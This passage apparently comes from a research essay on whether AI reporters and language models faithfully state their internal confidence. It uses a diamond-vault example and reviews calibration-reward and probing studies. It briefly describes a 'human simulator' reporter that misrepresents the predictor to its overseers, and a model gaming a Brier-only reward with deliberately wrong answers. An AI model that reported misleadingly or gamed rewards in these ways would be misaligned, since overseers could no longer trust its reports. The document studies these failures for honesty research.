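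When they adapt these definitions to language models, all but the last require the model to believe the claim, which they interpret as having high confidence in it relative to the other possible answers. The predictor in the vault fails this requirement on the night of a swap, because it gives "not swapped" nine times the probability of "swapped". A confidence of 0.1 in the guilty guard might meet the requirement if 0.05 for every other guard is low enough by comparison, but the two most popular definitions would also require a justification or an intellectual virtue behind that confidence.

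The definitions can disagree even about a claim a model confidently accepts. In tests by Fierro and colleagues, Llama 3 answered that platypuses are mammals and that they lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. The strictest version of the true-belief definition requires a belief to be consistent with everything else the model believes, so under that version Llama 3 does not know that platypuses are mammals. But it does know this if knowledge is justified true belief, because it could correctly explain, step by step, why they are mammals.

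Fifty-four percent of the philosophers said that language models don't currently know anything and 11 percent said that they do, while the computer scientists were almost evenly divided. Larger shares of both groups thought that language models could have knowledge in theory, at 24 percent of the philosophers and 55 percent of the computer scientists.

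## What a faithful report of a graded state should say

A predictor's internal states may contain information that its owner needs even when they don't amount to knowledge of a theft. In the vault, the owner learns about state *r* only through the reporter, which answers questions about those internal states. So we have to decide what the reporter should answer when the predictor gives "swapped" a probability of 0.1.

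### Honest answers from an unsure predictor

Christiano and colleagues set a modest standard. A reporter fails if it gives an answer that the model unambiguously knows is worse than another. They don't define knowing, but they list signs of it, one of which is that the model's predictions do much better in the real world than they would if the reporter's answer were right. For example, if a predictor forecasts perfect footage of a diamond because it has worked out that thieves will install a fake, its success depends on the fake, and "the diamond is safe" is a clear failure. State *r* lacks this sign because it is the same on the ten nights with a swap and the ninety without. A reporter that answers "no swap" on one of the ten nights is wrong, but it isn't withholding anything the predictor knows.

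In an appendix on errors in training data, Christiano and colleagues suggest penalizing a reporter only when a human is confident that its answer is worse than an alternative. This is hard to apply to uncertain answers, because one probability is rarely unambiguously worse than another. They ask whether, if the diamond stays in the room, it was worse to give this a probability of 10 percent than 90 percent.

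Their solution is to have the reporter answer questions about one possible world at a time. The predictor draws a sample from its probability distribution, and each sample is one complete account of what happened that night. A swap either occurs in that account or doesn't, so a yes/no answer about it is clearly right or wrong. To get a probability, we draw many samples and count the answers. When the predictor is in state *r*, about ten samples in a hundred contain a swap. A reporter that always answered "no swap" would be wrong about all ten, an error that a single answer about the real night would hide.

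Another appendix applies the same idea to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. The predictor assigns probabilities to complete histories of the grid, while people think in terms of larger objects that move across it. If someone asks how likely an object is to be in a certain place, the intended reporter adds up the probabilities of all the histories in which the cells there form that object. This sum is the probability the predictor itself assigns to the object being there.

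The reporter that Christiano and colleagues want to avoid, the human simulator, instead gives the probability that a person would give after seeing the predicted footage. In one of their examples, a plan includes an innocent-looking step that helps to corrupt the camera. The predictor gives tampering a probability of 49 percent and a successful defense of the diamond 1 percent, so the footage has about a 50 percent chance of looking fine. People who don't understand the step would think such footage equally likely to result from tampering or a successful defense. The human simulator therefore divides the 50 percent equally and reports a 25 percent chance of a successful defense. That number is suitably cautious, but it badly misrepresents the predictor, because it is 25 times the probability the predictor gave.

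### What a yes/no answer leaves out

On the hundred nights with a flicker, a reporter that always answers "no swap" is right 90 percent of the time but never mentions the risk. Suppose an inspection costs 5 and prevents a loss of 100 if there has been a swap. At a credence of 0.1, skipping the inspection has an expected cost of 10, so the owner should inspect. An owner who skips every inspection because the reporter said "no swap" loses 1,000 over the hundred nights, while inspecting every time would cost 500.

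A reporter that has to choose the likelier answer reports "no" at any credence below 0.5, but an inspection is worthwhile only above 0.05. The owner therefore gets the same "no" on nights when they should inspect and on nights when inspecting would waste money, so distrusting every "no" doesn't solve the problem.

The percentage of right answers doesn't reveal the problem either. Suppose another reporter can use predictor B, which has a microphone, and answers "swap" on all 20 nights with a noise. It is right on the ten nights with a swap and the 80 silent nights, and wrong on the other ten, so it too is right 90 percent of the time. But an owner who inspects whenever it answers "swap" spends 100 and loses no diamonds.

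Reporting the predictor's probability lets each owner decide whether to inspect based on their own costs. An alarm that goes off whenever the probability exceeds 0.05 would suit this owner, but not one whose inspections cost 20, who should inspect only above 0.2.

### Faithful and corrected numbers

Predictor C uses 0.4 on nights with a flicker, although a swap happens on only a tenth of those nights. A faithful reporter gives the number C uses, 0.4. A corrected reporter gives 0.1, which is calibrated and halves the average Brier penalty but no longer describes C's state. The two reports are the same when the predictor is calibrated, as A is, so we can tell which kind of reporter we have only by testing it on a miscalibrated predictor.

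A reporter trained on true answers with a strictly proper scoring rule learns to give the corrected number. Suppose there was a swap on a fraction $o_s$ of the training nights when the predictor was in state $s$, and the reporter answers $R_s$ on all of them. By the equation that separated out miscalibration earlier, its average Brier penalty on those nights is $(R_s-o_s)^2 + o_s(1-o_s)$, which is lowest when $R_s = o_s$. The number the predictor uses, $c_s$, does not appear in this formula, so training gives the reporter no reason to repeat it. For C's state the best answer is 0.1, and it would still be 0.1 if C used 0.7. To train a faithful reporter, we would have to penalize $(R_s-c_s)^2$ instead, and we would need some other way of finding $c_s$, such as drawing samples from the predictor or observing how its controller trades the risk of theft against the cost of inspections.

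A reporter with access to more of the network can give numbers even further from those the predictor uses. Suppose an early layer of predictor A registers the noise but later layers don't use it. Training on true answers teaches the reporter to give 0.5 on noisy nights and 0 on silent ones. The owner would find these numbers useful, but A uses 0.1 on all of those nights.

The derivation also assumes that the labels are true. If the labels come from guards who notice only two of the ten swaps, the reporter learns to answer 0.02, as a human simulator would.

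An owner deciding whether to inspect usually wants the corrected number. If an inspection costs 20, C's 0.4 seems to justify one, but at the real theft rate of 0.1 an inspection prevents an average loss of only 10. Engineers who want to know why C's controller keeps ordering such inspections need the faithful number, 0.4, because 0.1 wouldn't explain the orders. Corrected reports would look perfectly calibrated, so engineers who saw only those might never discover C's mistake.

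The correction also depends on the training nights being typical. If thieves later strike on 40 of every 100 nights with a flicker, the corrected reporter will still report 0.1, for an average Brier penalty of 0.33. C's 0.4 would then be calibrated, and its average penalty would be 0.24.

Giving both numbers would serve both purposes if the report explained that the predictor uses 0.4 and that a swap happened on one in ten past nights in this state. The owner shouldn't average them as independent opinions, because the 0.1 already takes C's state into account. If only one number can be given and there is a good record of past nights, the faithful number has an advantage, because anyone with the record can correct it. Nobody can work backward from the corrected number, since A's 0.1 and C's 0.4 both become 0.1. Where people can't find out whether the diamond was swapped, which is the case that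 motivated Christiano and colleagues, there are no true labels to learn a correction from. The faithful number is then the only one we could hope to get, and the owner should know that nobody has checked it against the facts.

Language models can resemble predictor C. In the contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues, models overestimated their chances of success and acted roughly rationally on those estimates. Scaling down the stated estimates would help someone deciding whether to hire the models, but would make it harder to explain why they accepted so many contracts. The stated estimates still may not have been fully faithful. As Claude Sonnet 3.5 experienced failures, it accepted far fewer contracts, while its stated chance of success fell only a little. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion, but the confidence behind its decisions may also have fallen further than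 the number it stated.

### Rewarding models for stating their confidence

In 2022, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in an answer. The training target was how often such answers were right, so by the argument above the model was learning a corrected number. They also warned that a calibrated model may only be imitating a calibrated person, a warning Keeling and Street cite. The same problem applies to the vault, where a reporter could repeat what an experienced guard would say about flickers. It would then report 0.1 whether the predictor used 0.1, 0.4 or 0.99.

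Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, usually learn by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward treats a lucky guess like a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model also state a confidence $q$ and subtracted a Brier penalty:

$$\text{reward} = a - (q-a)^2$$

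Here $a$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - \left[(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)\right] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The model gets the highest expected score by choosing the answer with the highest $p$ and stating $q = p$, which gives an expected score of $p^2$. If one answer is right 60 percent of the time and another 30 percent, the highest expected score is 0.36 for the first and 0.09 for the second.

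Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating a confidence of 0. Replacing the Brier penalty with the logarithmic one can also favor deliberately wrong answers, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. An answer with an even chance of being right would then score at best 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would score 0.

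Damani and colleagues trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer with incomplete information. They tested it on similar questions and on six other sets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. The table gives the share of correct answers and the expected calibration error.

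| Training | HotpotQA, right | HotpotQA, calibration error | Other sets, right | Other sets, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The penalty greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. In a separate experiment on mathematics, it lowered the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. The model had also learned to analyze its uncertainty in writing before stating a number, but this explains only part of the improvement. When the researchers told it to skip the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. Asking the model trained without the penalty to write such an analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

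The model's stated confidence remained unreliable on unfamiliar subjects. Its error of 0.21 was large, and its confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 1.

Two later methods, like the original, judge a model's stated confidence by whether its answer was right, but they use this standard differently in training. DCPO, a 2026 method that *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* describes, trains the reasoning tokens and the confidence tokens separately, because accuracy and calibration can pull a model's weights in conflicting directions. *RL-ARC* (2026) combines a Brier score with the confidence that a model states in both its reasoning and its answer.

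### Whether the number matches an internal state

A calibration reward could succeed by changing the confidence that the model uses, as if C had become A, or by leaving that confidence alone and training the model to report "10 percent" when it uses 0.4. Training can change either the model's reasoning or its report, since the same weights produce both, and the reward depends only on the model's answers. Damani and colleagues checked the model's stated confidence against the correct answers, not against an internal state, so we can't tell from their results which change occurred.

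Research on models without this training suggests that stated confidence and internal signals can differ widely. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied three families of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one probe to estimate how often a model would answer a question correctly and another to estimate the confidence it would state. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe's estimates correlated at 0.80 with the model's actual success rate. But the two probes relied on nearly perpendicular directions in the model's activations. Pushing the activations along a direction associated with high stated confidence changed the confidence the models stated. On mathematics problems, it raised Mistral's average from 23 to 99 percent.

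Miao and Ungar conclude that the models have the information they need for accurate statements of confidence but fail to express it. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) likewise calls the problem a "readout failure". This may be right, but the success of the first probe is weaker evidence for it than it seems. A probe trained on right and wrong answers learns the corrected number, just as a reporter trained on them does. It could find signs that a question is hard and turn them into a calibrated probability, even if the model never used those signs as a degree of confidence. Miao and Ungar also built a system that adjusts a model's stated confidence to match such a probe, which reduced calibration errors by a factor of four to seven. The system's reports are corrected, but they may not be faithful.

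Evidence about what a model does is more informative here. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* reports the effects of removing news articles from a forecasting model's prompt. When an article had strongly influenced the forecast, removing it often changed the forecast but not the written reasoning. Changes in the probes' readings had a correlation of 0.57 with changes in the model's behavior, compared with 0.22 for changes in its reasoning. The probes were therefore detecting something connected with the forecasts, not just signs of difficulty that the model ignored.

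Stated confidence also seems to have an internal source. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes a test that alters a model's activations just after its answer. The request to rate confidence comes later, so the change should affect the rating only if the model has already stored some confidence and later retrieves it. According to Miao and Ungar, Kumaran and colleagues found in 2026 that models do store and retrieve confidence this way. A statement with an internal source can still be inaccurate, and *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* found that stated confidence only partly conveys a model's internal signals.

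One could train a model to report something about itself, such as how consistent its answers are, instead of how often it is right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tried this with a small model, Gemma 3 4B. The planned experiment had a negative result, and only a change made afterward produced an improvement. Even successful training would have taught the model to report how much its answers vary, which may differ from the confidence it uses in decisions.

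A better test would use a model trained with a calibration reward and a subject on which it is still miscalibrated, since faithful and corrected numbers differ there. Researchers could look for an internal quantity that sets the odds at which the model accepts a bet, then alter it. If the stated number moved with the bets and matched the odds, that would be good evidence of a faithful report. If the bets changed while the model kept stating 0.1, its calibration would reflect its past record rather than its present state.
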